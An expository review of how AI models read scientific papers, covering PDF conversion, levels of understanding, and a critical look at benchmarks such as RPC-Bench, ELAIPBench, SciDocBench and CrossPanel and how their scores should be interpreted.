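# How well AI models understand scientific papers, and what that means for automated research

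## What understanding a research paper involves

Scientists use AI models to find, summarise and check research papers, and some AI systems read papers as part of research they carry out largely on their own. Both uses raise the question of what a model must get right about a paper before a scientist or another program can build on it.

Suppose a paper reports that a new training method raises the accuracy of an image classifier from 71.2% to 74.8%. Anyone who wants to build on that result needs to know that 74.8% belongs to the large version of the classifier, not the small one. They need the method in enough detail to repeat it. They also need to notice, perhaps from a line in an appendix, that the new method was tested with a different learning rate (the size of each training step) and that the comparison was run only once. A summary can report the accuracy gain correctly and still be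 a poor basis for further work if it leaves out these details.

Most models that read papers are foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and people can use for many tasks. Language models work with text, and vision-language models also take images, such as a figure or a whole page. An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools for tasks such as running code, searching and writing files.

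A research copilot reads, explains or checks papers for a scientist who makes the decisions. In end-to-end automated research, agents carry a project from question to finished paper with little or no human work. The same reading error can do much more harm there. A scientist who doubts a number from a copilot can check it against the table in the paper, but an agent that uses the wrong number as its baseline may design experiments, run them and write up the comparison before anyone checks.

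### How a paper reaches a model

Most papers circulate as PDF files. The format fixes where each character sits on the page. It does not record which characters form a word, a paragraph or a table, as *Ontology-aligned structuring and reuse of multimodal materials data and workflows* (2026) explains. Software therefore has to convert the file in one of two ways. For text input, a program called a parser reconstructs the running text. For page-image input, software turns each page into an image and passes it to a vision-language model.

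Either way the model receives tokens, each of which is a short word, a piece of a longer one, or a patch of an image. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at once. A single paper usually fits. *PeerQA* (Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych, 2025), a set of questions about papers, reports an average of 11,723 tokens per paper. Anthropic's *PDF support*, the documentation for sending PDFs to its Claude models, puts the text of one page at 1,500 to 3,000 tokens and allows up to 600 pages in a request. But a hundred average papers would need more than a million tokens, so an agent surveying a field has to choose what to read in full. Most public systems for end-to-end automated research index only abstracts, according to *PARNESS* (2026), which describes one such system. That system converts whole papers but falls back on the abstract when it cannot obtain the full text.

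Text input can lose information that a page conveys by position, such as which column a word belongs to. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s, where digitisation joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in another. The term probably entered later papers through a translation error, as the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. When Snoswell and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 passages from the original papers to complete, it consistently produced the phrase, and they found the error again in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

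Figures and tables break up text in a similar way. GROBID, a widely used parser for scientific papers, is weakest on pages where a figure or table interrupts the reading order or its contents get mixed into the surrounding paragraphs, according to *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (2026). A model can't recover text that the parser drops, however well it reasons, and Baumgärtner and colleagues found that GROBID occasionally missed whole paragraphs, including some that held the evidence for an answer.

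Extracting text from a PDF damages equations more than prose, because a raised 2 and an ordinary 2 mean different things. Horn and Keuper (2025), in *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs*, tested more than 20 parsers on 100 generated pages containing 2,052 formulas. They scored each extracted formula from 0 to 10 for how well it kept its meaning. The vision-language models Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 9.8, while GROBID averaged 5.7. The pages were artificial and had no tables or figures, so real papers are probably harder to parse, but the gap is wide enough to matter to anyone who uses an older parser to prepare a mathematical paper for a model.

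Extracting a table from a paper can preserve a number but lose its label. *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction Using The SciEx Framework* (2025) lists merged cells and nested headers among the causes of misaligned or lost data. In the classifier paper, a lost heading could make 74.8% look like the small model's result. This would be a misattributed number, meaning a real number reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows how this error can start, with a parser that kept all three scores on a page but dropped one of the labels.

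The same study tested 58 parsers and vision-language models, with releases up to September 2026, on 1,475 generated pages. The overall score averages the accuracy of text, formulas and tables. The best system scored 87.2 out of 100 on clean pages. When the study added degraded and photographed copies, GLM-5.3-Flash had the best average, at 79.7, but it scored only 60.4 on reading order, which was scored separately. The pages include invoices, medical records and contracts, so the figures are at best a rough guide to research papers, but they show that conversion still introduces errors with recent models.

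Page-image input keeps the layout but can lose fine detail. According to Google's *Document understanding*, the documentation for its Gemini models, the service counts each page as 258 tokens and shrinks large pages to at most 3,072 pixels a side. An image token can carry more information than a text token, so 258 is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 1,500 to 3,000, but a small axis label or a subscript in a legend could easily be lost. Older papers can also be poorly scanned, with truncated axes and unreadable scales. In *RPC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models did worse on questions about whole papers when given page images than when given text.

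The obvious remedy is to send the model both the text and an image of every page, and the large commercial services now do. OpenAI describes this approach in its developer documentation, *File inputs*. Anthropic does the same, as does Google for Gemini 3. But settings still affect what the model receives, so two people can get different answers from the same model about the same figure if only one of them has sent the image. OpenAI offers a high-detail mode for dense charts and small print, which is the default only for GPT-5.6 and later models. When developers use Claude through one of Amazon's interfaces, it receives only the text, and so cannot see charts, unless they turn on citations.

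### Four levels of understanding

Whether a model "really" understands anything is an old dispute, and a scientist choosing a copilot does not have to settle it. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) sets out a functional definition, on which performance on specific tasks is what shows understanding. The choice of tasks then carries most of the weight. Chess served as a proxy for machine understanding for nearly 50 years, until researchers gave it up. For research papers, four kinds of task matter:

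1. Find a stated fact. The reader can report that the large classifier reached 74.8%, and can recognise when the paper does not give the figure.
2. Explain a method or result and the reason for it. The reader can say how the training method works and why the authors expected it to help.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports a claim. The reader sees that the change in learning rate could account for the gain of 3.6 points, and that one run cannot rule out luck.
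4. Use the paper to rebuild or extend the work. The reader can write code that reaches 74.8%, or design the experiment that separates the method from the learning rate.

Explanation can be tested separately, with what-if questions. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) draws on philosophers of science who measure understanding by how many of these questions a reader answers correctly, and how precisely. A model that can only paraphrase the authors' reasons will struggle to say what would have happened if they had left out a step. Rebuilding has long been a standard for human readers too. Teaching material from the Open University describes the most thorough pass through a paper as an attempt to "virtually re-implement" it.

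A reader who succeeds at one level may fail at the next, because each level requires something that the paper may not supply. Authors usually state their results and reasons, so a reader can find and explain them from the text alone. Judging the claim requires outside knowledge and a willingness to disagree with the paper's argument, since authors seldom point out the control experiment they should have run. Rebuilding the work requires knowing all the small decisions that the authors left out. The levels also don't follow a strict order, since an agent with the authors' code may reproduce a number without being able to explain it.

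When people examine other people, they have good reason to infer one ability from another. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of why. It defines a "keystone" as a minimal set of questions such that any person who answers all of them correctly must interpret the concept correctly in every case. Short exams work because human misunderstandings are few and follow patterns, so a handful of questions can rule them all out. The same exam is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand things in the ways that people do.

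"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that exams designed for people are valid tests of a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do. Its experiment suggests that models do not. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time at producing or editing an example. They also misjudged whether a given example fitted the concept about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme. These models are old now, and none of the tasks involved a research paper, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the argument about exams does not depend on them. A correct explanation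 of a method is weaker evidence that a model can apply the method than the same explanation from a student would be.

An agent can understand what a paper set out to do and still fail to advance it. *NatureBench* (2026) gave agents 90 problems from papers in Nature-family journals, along with the data but not the published method. The strongest agent clearly beat the published result on 17.8% of them. When agents failed, the most common causes were a wrong choice of method (45.1%) and too little computing time (24.4%). Misunderstanding the task was not a main cause. A failed attempt to rebuild or extend a study is therefore weak evidence that the agent misread the paper, unless someone checks where the attempt went wrong.

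### How tests score a reader

Two measures recur in tests of reading. Recall is the share of the real errors, or other relevant items, that a reader finds. Precision is the share of the reader's reported items that are real. If a paper contains ten errors and a model reports twelve, six of them real, its recall is 60% and its precision is 50%. A model can raise its recall by flagging every sentence, at the price of precision, so testers often combine the two in their harmonic mean:

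$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here that comes to about 55%.

Free-form answers can be graded with a rubric, a list of conditions that an answer must meet, each graded separately. An account of the classifier experiment might earn one point for naming the dataset and another for giving the learning rate. The grading can be done by a model judge, a language model that decides, for instance, whether "just under 75%" matches a reference answer of 74.8%. Model judges make large tests practical, but their grades need to be checked against human ones. Horn and Keuper had 30 people rate 250 pairs of formulas, and their model judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.78, against 0.34 for a method that compares characters. In one pair, the parser had got the numerator of a fraction wrong. The character method gave the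 pair 0.93 out of 1, while the model judge gave it 3 out of 10. Human grades are noisy too, and the three people who rated this pair gave it 1, 3 and 9.

Contamination is the presence of a test's papers or answers in a model's training data. A model trained on the classifier paper may answer "74.8%" from memory, in which case the test measures recall instead of reading. Contamination is hard to avoid because most test papers are public, and it gets worse as a test ages.

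### The first question sets

Early tests focused on finding and explaining. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo et al., 2021) introduced QASPER, a set of 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on natural language processing. People who worked in the field wrote the questions after reading only a paper's title and abstract. Others read the full paper, answered the questions, and marked the evidence. More than half of the answers based on text drew on several paragraphs, and about a tenth of the questions had no answer in the paper. The dataset used the papers' LaTeX source files to avoid PDF parsing errors. The best model of the time scored at least 27 points below the human readers on $F_1$, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference.

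Baumgärtner and colleagues objected that people who have read only an abstract ask generic questions, such as which baselines the authors used. The objection is fair for some of the questions, since Dasigi and colleagues had themselves judged a third of a sample general enough to fit most papers in the field. PeerQA instead took its questions from peer reviews, whose writers had read the paper closely, and asked the papers' own authors to answer them. The questions were better but far fewer, with 579 on 208 papers. Baumgärtner's team kept only questions that sought information from the paper, so PeerQA also lacks questions about whether the evidence supports a claim.

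Later tests have replaced both sets as measures of how well models read. Some are larger, some add figures, and others require the harder kinds of work, such as PaperBench, in which agents replicate machine-learning papers. QASPER is still used in research on search. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) uses 4,303 of its questions to test whether search methods find the right passages.

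## Tests that ask questions about one paper

RPC-Bench takes its questions from peer reviews, as PeerQA does, but is much larger. Chen and colleagues built it from OpenReview, a website where AI conferences publish reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. It has about 61,300 question-and-answer pairs, most of them for training models, on 4,150 papers. The test set has 2,787 questions on 200 papers from 2024, including 84 that conferences had rejected.

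### From review to question

A review usually contains many comments, which the authors answer in one long reply. GPT-4o first split each exchange into pairs of a comment and its reply. GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote each pair as a question and answer that would make sense on their own. GLM-4-Plus also discarded pairs whose questions couldn't be answered from the paper, such as those about corrected typos or promises of future work.

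For the validation and test sets, two annotators with at least a master's degree chose the better of the two versions or wrote their own, and two more people reviewed the result. Each question took them five to six minutes. People wrote about two-thirds of the final answers but only 19% of the final questions. They also checked that each answer appeared in the final version of the paper, because authors often add explanations and experiments after reading their reviews.

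Chen and colleagues sorted the questions into nine types:

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept understanding (what) | 4.3% | What is "cross-LoRA attention"? |
| Method disambiguation (what) | 8.9% | How do the positional embeddings of two model designs differ? |
| Method mechanics (how) | 9.9% | How does the paper normalise probabilities when it computes accuracy? |
| Motivation analysis (why) | 6.3% | Why did the authors not test the method on database queries? |
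| Method comparison | 11.8% | How does the method differ from others that search repeatedly? |
| Experimental exposition (what) | 13.1% | What happens to the results without a weight threshold? |
| Experimental setup (how) | 6.8% | Can an existing reward function start the search? |
| Experimental analysis (why) | 14.1% | What are the main errors in the paper's error analysis? |
| Claim verification (true or false) | 25.0% | Does the system beat human-written rewards at a given significance level? |

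Some of the questions are shallower than their labels suggest. The example of experimental analysis counts as a "why" question, but a reader can answer it by finding the section on errors and copying what it lists.

More generally, RPC-Bench mostly tests whether a model can find and explain what the authors wrote, because every reference answer comes from the authors and appears in their paper. Even claim verification tests whether a statement agrees with the paper, not whether the paper's evidence is good. (In CLAIM-BENCH, a separate test, models have to link claims to evidence.) If a reviewer of the classifier paper had objected that one run cannot support a gain of 3.6 points, and the authors had replied that the gain was clear, a model that sided with the reviewer would lose marks.

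### What a score of 68 means

Two model judges compare each free-form answer with the reference answer and grade it from 0 to 5 on correctness, completeness and conciseness. Chen and colleagues rescale the averages to run from 0 to 100. GPT-5, the best of the 28 models and systems they tested, scored 69.10 for correctness and 67.33 for completeness. The main score is the harmonic mean of the two:

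$$\frac{2 \times 69.10 \times 67.33}{69.10 + 67.33} = 68.20$$

GPT-5's score of 69.10 is an average grade of about 3.5 out of 5, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 misunderstood a third of the questions. The judges' instructions describe a grade between 3 and 4 as "good", with most of the content accurate and only rare errors. But a mixture of excellent answers and complete failures could produce the same average, so we can't tell much from the score about how often GPT-5 was wrong.

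The two halves of the score, correctness and completeness, also overlap. The instructions define correctness as the proportion of the reference answer that the model reproduces accurately, which is closer to recall than to precision. This may be why the two differ by less than four points for every large model that read the papers as text.

Chen and colleagues then multiply the main score by conciseness, which was 54.93% for GPT-5:

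$$68.20 \times 0.5493 = 37.46$$

There is a reasonable case for scoring answers on brevity. A model that can't tell which part of a paper matters can include everything that looks relevant, and a scientist then has to search the padding for the answer. One system in the test repeated a single sentence more than 100 times.

But multiplying the main score by conciseness lets style outweigh content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a main score of 64.64, against 45.29 for GLM-4.6V, a vision-language model reading page images. The adjustment lowered Claude's score to 20.05 and GLM-4.6V's to 29.23. Claude's answers averaged 3,925 characters, although the instructions set a limit of 3,000 and the reference answers averaged 830. Such long answers are a real fault in a copilot, but they don't mean that Claude understood the papers less well than GLM-4.6V.

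The clearest evidence against the combined score comes from small models that Chen and colleagues trained on their own question set. After training, Llama-3.1-8B understood papers no better than before, with a main score of 32.41 compared with 32.72. But its conciseness rose from 41.56 to 77.07, which nearly doubled its combined score, from 13.60 to 24.98. The figure to quote for understanding is therefore 68.20.

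### Which questions are hardest

Models did better on simple questions, such as those about concepts or clarifying a method, than on questions that needed more reasoning. Questions about experiments were the hardest, particularly those on experimental analysis, and the gap between easy and hard questions was larger when models read page images. Chen and colleagues think models struggle to combine figures and tables with a long text, but RPC-Bench's results don't show whether models have that problem or simply fail to read the figure. Another test, CrossPanel, examines figure reading.

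Accuracy on claim verification was also limited, but some of the errors were formatting errors. The instructions allowed only "True" or "False", but Claude Sonnet 4 replied "FalseTrue" to one question, and "True1" when it read the same paper as images. Chen and colleagues report that such replies lowered some models' scores.

### Text against page images

Every model that Chen and colleagues tested with both kinds of input did worse with page images:

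| Model | Text | Page images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.20 | 57.07 | −11.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.40 | 54.72 | −10.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.64 | 54.89 | −9.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.46 | 54.32 | −7.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.79 | 46.95 | −13.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.48 | 53.74 | −4.74 |
| Qwen3 | 56.26 | 20.16 | −36.10 |

They attribute this to models losing detail when they compress page images into tokens. In one example that fits this explanation, GPT-5 had to give the settings that a paper had used to fine-tune a model. From the text, it correctly gave a rank of 32, a learning rate of 0.0001 and the name of the small model used. From the page images, it gave a rank of 64, a learning rate of 0.0005 and the name of a larger model, without expressing any doubt. An agent that relied on the second answer to repeat the experiment would train the wrong model with the wrong settings.

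However, models reading text got the whole paper unless it was too long for their context window, while models reading images got only the first 15 pages. AI papers often put settings and extra experiments in appendices after that point, and authors who add material to satisfy a reviewer often put it there too. Some of the fall therefore probably comes from pages the models weren't given. Qwen3 seems to have had another problem as well. Its conciseness also fell by almost half, which suggests that it could not process a long series of images at all.

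A more recent comparison, *SciDocBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found a different result. It gave 13 models the same questions in two formats, one with every page as an image and the other with extracted text and the figures in their places. Scores were 1.96 points higher on average with page images, and nine of the 13 models did better with them. The differences between models were much larger than this average. Kimi-K2.5 gained 9.02 points from page images, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 6.96. Several things could explain the reversal from RPC-Bench. Most of the models were newer, all of them received every page, and some of the questions were about the layout itself.

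*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) helps explain why results vary so much. It tested seven models on text given either as characters or as images, including images of real research papers. The gap in performance between the two formats varied with the task and the data. The study attributes part of this gap to a mismatch between the test images and those the models saw in training, rather than to a basic limit on what the models can see. Developers can fix that kind of problem with more training.

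Text still has an advantage when a system has to search first. *IRPAPERS* (2026) asked systems 180 questions about precise details of methods, which they answered after searching 166 papers. With five retrieved documents, answers based on text scored 0.82 for agreement with the reference answers, and answers based on page images scored 0.71. *Document-as-Image Representations Fall Short for Scientific Retrieval* (2026) found that searching page images generally worked worse than searching text, especially for papers with a lot of text. It also found that a mixture of text and images did better than page images alone.

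### Giving the model only part of the paper

Some systems also search within a single paper. In retrieval-augmented generation, software selects the passages that seem most relevant to a question, and a model answers from those. This saves computing time, but the selected passages may leave out a sentence needed for the answer.

The five retrieval systems in RPC-Bench did badly, with scores ranging from 16.77 for VDocRAG to 30.28 for HippoRAG2. Chen and colleagues give two reasons. Sometimes the system missed the right passage. When asked what was new in a method for searching text, a system called MemoRAG failed to retrieve the main innovations and described a method for scheduling jobs instead. In other cases the system found the right passage, but the model could not use it. When asked when a mathematical quantity is negative, MemoRAG retrieved the sentences containing the answer but described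 players and units in a game.

These scores are weak evidence against retrieval, though, because the retrieval systems ran on small models. Two small models without retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, scored 32.72 and 35.27 before any extra training, only a few points above HippoRAG2. Most of the gap between HippoRAG2 and GPT-5 is therefore probably due to model size.

### Questions written to be hard

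Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to write questions for *ELAIPBench* that a model could not answer by finding the right sentence. The test has 403 multiple-choice questions on 137 AI papers. A model gets credit only if it picks every correct option and no wrong ones, and 315 of the questions have more than one correct option. Because the questions are multiple-choice, the answers can be graded without a model as judge.

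The team recruited 20 researchers and paid them to compete. Ten wrote questions about papers they knew well. If any of three language models answered a question correctly, the writer had to make it harder, and 67% of questions failed this check at first. Four other researchers then tried to answer from the writer's chosen excerpts, to confirm that the paper supported the answer. Finally, six more tried to answer from the whole paper. The writer earned most when this last reader got the answer wrong. A reader who got it right within 20 minutes earned the bonus instead of the writer.

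DeepSeek-V3 had the best score, at 39.95%, and GPT-5 got 38.71%. Dai and colleagues compare these figures with a human score of 48.14%, which they describe as the accuracy of experts within 20 minutes. But the human score follows directly from how they defined difficulty:

- 85 questions were "easy", because the reader answered correctly within 20 minutes.
- 109 were "moderate", because the reader answered correctly but took longer.
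- 209 were "hard", because the reader answered incorrectly.

The easy and moderate questions together make up 194 of the 403 questions, or 48.14%, so the human score includes correct answers given after the time limit. Within 20 minutes, the readers answered 85 questions (21%) correctly, about half as many as DeepSeek-V3.

No model got more than two of the 209 hard questions right (0.96%), far fewer than random guessing would. When two or three of four options are correct, there are only ten possible answers, so a guesser would get at least 20 right on average. On the 194 questions that the human readers answered correctly, DeepSeek-V3 scored about 82%.

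The wrong options may have been plausible enough to mislead both people and models. Or some of the official answers may be wrong or debatable. The check against excerpts should have caught many bad answers, but perhaps not all. One published example asks which approach "most effectively" deals with poor search results, which implies a single answer, but the key gives two. Whatever the cause, over half of the test can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one, and an overall score near 40% badly understates how well models did on the questions that people could answer.

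Dai and colleagues also found that extra reasoning did not help. Six of seven models did worse when asked to think step by step. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 39.95% to 29.78%, and GPT-5 from 38.71% to 35.24%. Models built to reason at length did no better, with 37.22% for GPT-5's thinking mode and 9.68% for QwQ-32B. The team examined a sample of 30 wrong answers and found that in more than half, the model had reached the right answer and then rejected it. In one, QwQ-32B had to identify a paper's hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose themselves. It correctly included a threshold of 10%, then dropped it, reasoning that the authors had fixed the value without tuning it.

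The experiment also put reasoning models at a disadvantage by stopping them after 4,096 tokens. A model still reasoning at that point gives no answer and scores zero. QwQ-32B produced the longest chains of reasoning and scored below the roughly 13% that guessing would earn on the whole test, as one would expect if it often hit the limit. Wu and colleagues saw this problem even with a limit eight times as high, when Qwen3.6-27B gave a final answer in only 323 of 496 cases. Dai and colleagues read the outputs, so their finding that models sometimes reverse a correct answer is believable, but their scores don't show that reasoning makes models worse at reading papers.

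Retrieval gave similarly poor results. Adding five retrieved passages from the same paper to the full text lowered accuracy. The full text already contained those passages, so retrieval could only emphasize parts of the paper, and often they were the wrong parts. Adding web pages brought small gains for a few models, including GPT-5.

### Who grades, and what the models have seen before

No scientists have answered RPC-Bench's 2,787 questions under the same conditions as the models, so we can't tell whether a competent reader would score above or below 68.20. A person too would lose marks for a good answer that used different words or stressed a different point from the authors.

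GPT-5 also helped to grade its own answers. Chen and colleagues compared three candidate judges with human annotators on 300 questions and chose the two that agreed with the annotators most, Gemini 3 and GPT-5. Averaging the two judges' scores and giving them a reference answer both limit any bias. But the main results report only the average, so a reader can't check whether GPT-5 scored its own answers too highly. Its lead of 2.80 points over GPT-5.2 is small enough for such a bias to matter.

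The judges were better at ranking models than at grading single answers. Their ranking of the models had a correlation of about 0.92 with the human ranking. They scored about 0.73 at predicting which of two answers a person would prefer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ten-point difference between two models is therefore probably real, but the grade for any one answer is much less certain.

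Contamination is harder to rule out, because the papers in RPC-Bench were public, and so were the reviews and replies that supplied the answers. In their appendix, Chen and colleagues point out that the test uses only papers from 2024 and that they reworded the questions and answers. They also argue that memory alone would not be enough to answer questions that draw on several parts of a paper. If memory explained the scores, they say, newer models would do steadily better, but GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.

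The last argument is weak, because two models that have both seen a paper can still differ for other reasons. The date of the papers doesn't help much either, as a model released in August 2025 may well have trained on text from 2024. The choice of papers increases the risk, because the accepted papers in the collection all had at least 50 citations, so other papers and websites are likely to discuss them. Dai and colleagues instead told their question writers to avoid famous papers. A simple check would be to ask the questions without supplying the paper and see how many the model can still answer, but Chen and colleagues don't list this among their safeguards.

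Both tests cover only computer science, for practical reasons. AI conferences publish their reviews on OpenReview, and most other fields don't. Dai and colleagues recruited AI researchers, and even their 403 questions took six months and cost about $7,000. The results may not apply to clinical trials or chemistry papers, where readers need to know different things about how the work was done.

### Scores of newer models

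The scores on both tests reflect AI models as of 2025. The newest models on Chen and colleagues' leaderboard date from December 2025, although the paper appeared at a conference in July 2026. Wizwand's *Paper Understanding on ELAIPBench*, a third-party leaderboard, has an April 2026 entry with a score of 43.7, but that entry is for GPT-5, a 2025 model, running inside an agent framework called AgentSPEX.

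Newer models have scores on similar tests, but these depend heavily on who wrote the questions. For *ResearchQA*, Imran and Solanky (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 6,211 questions about 494 papers from eight fields. They put 100 of the questions to eight models, and a Gemini model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For factual accuracy, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.97, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 4.98 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 5. Progress since GPT-5 can't explain these high scores, because GPT-4.1, which predates GPT-5, averaged 4.91. Questions a model writes from a passage are evidently much easier than questions that puzzled a reviewer.

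Imran and Solanky also required the models to support their answers with quotations, which a program looked up in the paper. This check separated the models much better than the judge did. Only 83% of GPT-5.4's quotations and 81% of Claude Opus 4.7's matched the text. Some of the others may be loose paraphrases or may have failed to match because the text was extracted badly, so the share of invented quotations is probably lower than these figures imply. The test also included questions with a false premise, such as one about the placebo group in a study that had none. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 87% of these without an unverifiable quotation, and GPT-5.4 answered 78%. These percentages fit a set of just 23 questions, which would make the difference between the two models two questions.

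SciDocBench is harder, and its results cover models available by September 2026. Experts wrote its 124 questions, which come from five scientific fields. Some involve several papers, code or data. Wu and colleagues asked each question in English and Chinese and in both document formats. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 62.60 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 61.00 and Gemini 3.6 Flash at 59.87. Wu and colleagues used fixed rules to grade 57 of the questions and a model judge to grade all but one of the rest. In a check of 100 responses, the judge's grades agreed with a human expert's 92% of the time.

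Wu and colleagues dropped every question that four strong models all answered correctly, so the test leaves out much of what models do reliably. Claude Opus 5's score of 62.60 therefore does not mean that it fails at more than a third of the reading that scientists do. There is also no human score to compare it with. The selection makes progress look faster than it was. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 53.41, was one of the four models, so its mistakes helped decide which questions stayed in, while Claude Opus 5's did not.

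Models show a different pattern of errors on SciDocBench than on RPC-Bench. They did best at checking claims against evidence, averaging 62.69, and worse at extracting information (51.18) and at locating and interpreting parts of a document (46.54). SciDocBench often asks for a complete list or an exact value, which makes these last two tasks harder than they sound, whereas RPC-Bench gives partial credit for a good explanation. When Wu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 for the metrics in one section of a paper, it gave all four but added two that did not belong there.

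## Tests of reading scientific figures

*CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested figure reading directly, whereas the RPC-Bench scores don't show how often models misread a figure. Many scientific figures have several panels, so a reader has to find the right data before reading any value.

### From the right group to the right value

One CrossPanel question uses a figure that shows sensory and motor results at different times for several arms, the groups a study compares. The reader must identify one arm by its upper quartile (the value that a quarter of results lie above) on the sensory measure at six months, then report that arm's median (the middle value) on the motor measure at twelve months. The correct arm is the blue one, and its motor median is about 0.5.

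Lu and colleagues divide the work into four steps, each with its own name:

1. Object: choose the blue arm.
2. Condition: use the upper quartile at six months for the first reading, and the median at twelve months for the second.
3. Binding: find the blue arm again among the motor results.
4. Query: read its median as about 0.5.

A model that chooses the wrong arm can still carry out the last two steps, binding and query, correctly. It then reports a real median from a different group, and an automated project would attribute that number to the wrong group. The audit therefore grades binding and query at whatever object and location the model chose, which distinguishes choosing the wrong arm from misreading the right one.

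CrossPanel has 2,650 multiple-choice questions from eight disciplines, mostly biology, medicine, materials science and chemistry. AI models helped to write the questions, and people checked each one against its figure. In 2,155 of them, the dependent questions, the first finding determines what to look up next, as in the example. In the other 495, the reader can look up each observation separately. All 15 models did worse on the dependent questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the best overall score, 73.40%. It scored 85.86% on the separate lookups and 70.53% on the dependent questions.

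### Right answers with wrong evidence

Each model had to choose one of four options and briefly explain its choice. For 251 of the questions, GPT-6 Astra compared every model's explanation with a human-reviewed record of the facts and marked each of the four steps as supported, wrong, missing or unresolved.

An answer is jointly correct if the model picks the right option and its explanation gets all four steps right. An explanation that leaves out a required fact fails, even if everything in it is true. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite picked the right option for 190 of the 251 questions, or 75.70%. Of those 190 explanations, 16 contained an explicit factual error and eight were incomplete:

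$$\frac{190 - 16 - 8}{251} = \frac{166}{251} = 66.14\%$$

Of its right answers, 8.42% (16 of 190) came with an explicit error, the lowest share among the 15 models. The highest was 56.64%, for the small model Molmo2-8B. For example, another model named the right molecular state but reported that its population had changed by −10 percentage points, when the figure showed −6.

Lucky guesses could account for much of this. With four options, a model that cannot read the figure will still be right about a quarter of the time, and its explanation will usually be wrong. If a model answers a share $A$ of the questions correctly and guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, the share it can really answer is:

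$$\frac{A - 0.25}{0.75}$$

For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite this gives 67.6%, close to its joint score of 66.14%. The table compares the two figures for five of the models, all in percentages:

| Model | Right answers | Right answers after correcting for guessing | Jointly correct | Right answers with an explicit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 75.70 | 67.6 | 66.14 | 8.42 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.11 | 62.8 | 57.37 | 18.78 |
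| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.31 | 61.7 | 62.55 | 10.61 |
| GPT-4o | 52.99 | 37.3 | 37.45 | 24.81 |
| Molmo2-8B | 45.02 | 26.7 | 14.34 | 56.64 |

For nine of the 15 models, the corrected score is within three points of the joint score. The weakest models do much worse than the correction predicts. Real models don't guess at random, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that the multiple-choice format accounts for many of the right answers that models pair with wrong evidence. Many of the same misreadings would produce wrong answers if a scientist asked an open question, with no options to choose from. The joint score is therefore the better guide to how well these models read figures.

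Other checks also suggest that models guess. Six models still scored between 30% and 35% when Lu and colleagues gave them the questions without the figures. For two of them, adding the figures raised the score by only about five points, which could be chance. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained 33 points from the figures, so it was clearly using them. But it changed its answer to 82 of 247 questions when Lu and colleagues reordered the options, although its overall score hardly changed.

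The audit also reversed the ranking of two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave two more right answers than GPT-5.4 mini, but 13 fewer jointly correct ones. There is some reason for caution, because OpenAI makes both GPT-5.4 mini and the judge, and Lu and colleagues don't report how often human graders agreed with the judge.

A wrong explanation also doesn't prove that the model used the wrong evidence. Models sometimes give reasons that don't match how they reached an answer, so a model might read the blue arm correctly and describe it badly. That would still be a problem for a scientist who relies on the explanation to check the answer.

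### Telling a model where to look

Reading errors were the most common kind of explicit error for every model. They appeared in 66.53% of the worst model's answers and 18.73% of the best model's. Models might make these errors because they can't see small details, in which case larger images should help. To test this, Lu and colleagues gave models two kinds of help with 57 questions.

One aid was a human-verified hint about the object and conditions. In the example, it would direct the model to the blue arm and the twelve-month motor results without giving the median. The other aid was a set of four image tiles, which were overlapping quarters of the figure, added to the full image. The model succeeded if it reported the correct observation for the correct target.

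Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded on 29 of the 57 questions without either kind of help. With the hint alone it succeeded on 42, a gain of 22.81 percentage points (95% interval: 10.53 to 36.84). It succeeded on 30 with the tiles alone and on 39 with both. This model's main problem was finding the right data, since it could often read the value from the original image once it was told where to look.

Choosing the wrong object may not explain the whole gain from the hint. In the larger audit, the same model identified the object correctly in 86% of its answers, so a hint could correct the object in only 14%. The 57 questions may have been harder than average. The hint also removes one of the question's two steps, and a model may read a value more accurately when it doesn't also have to find the object.

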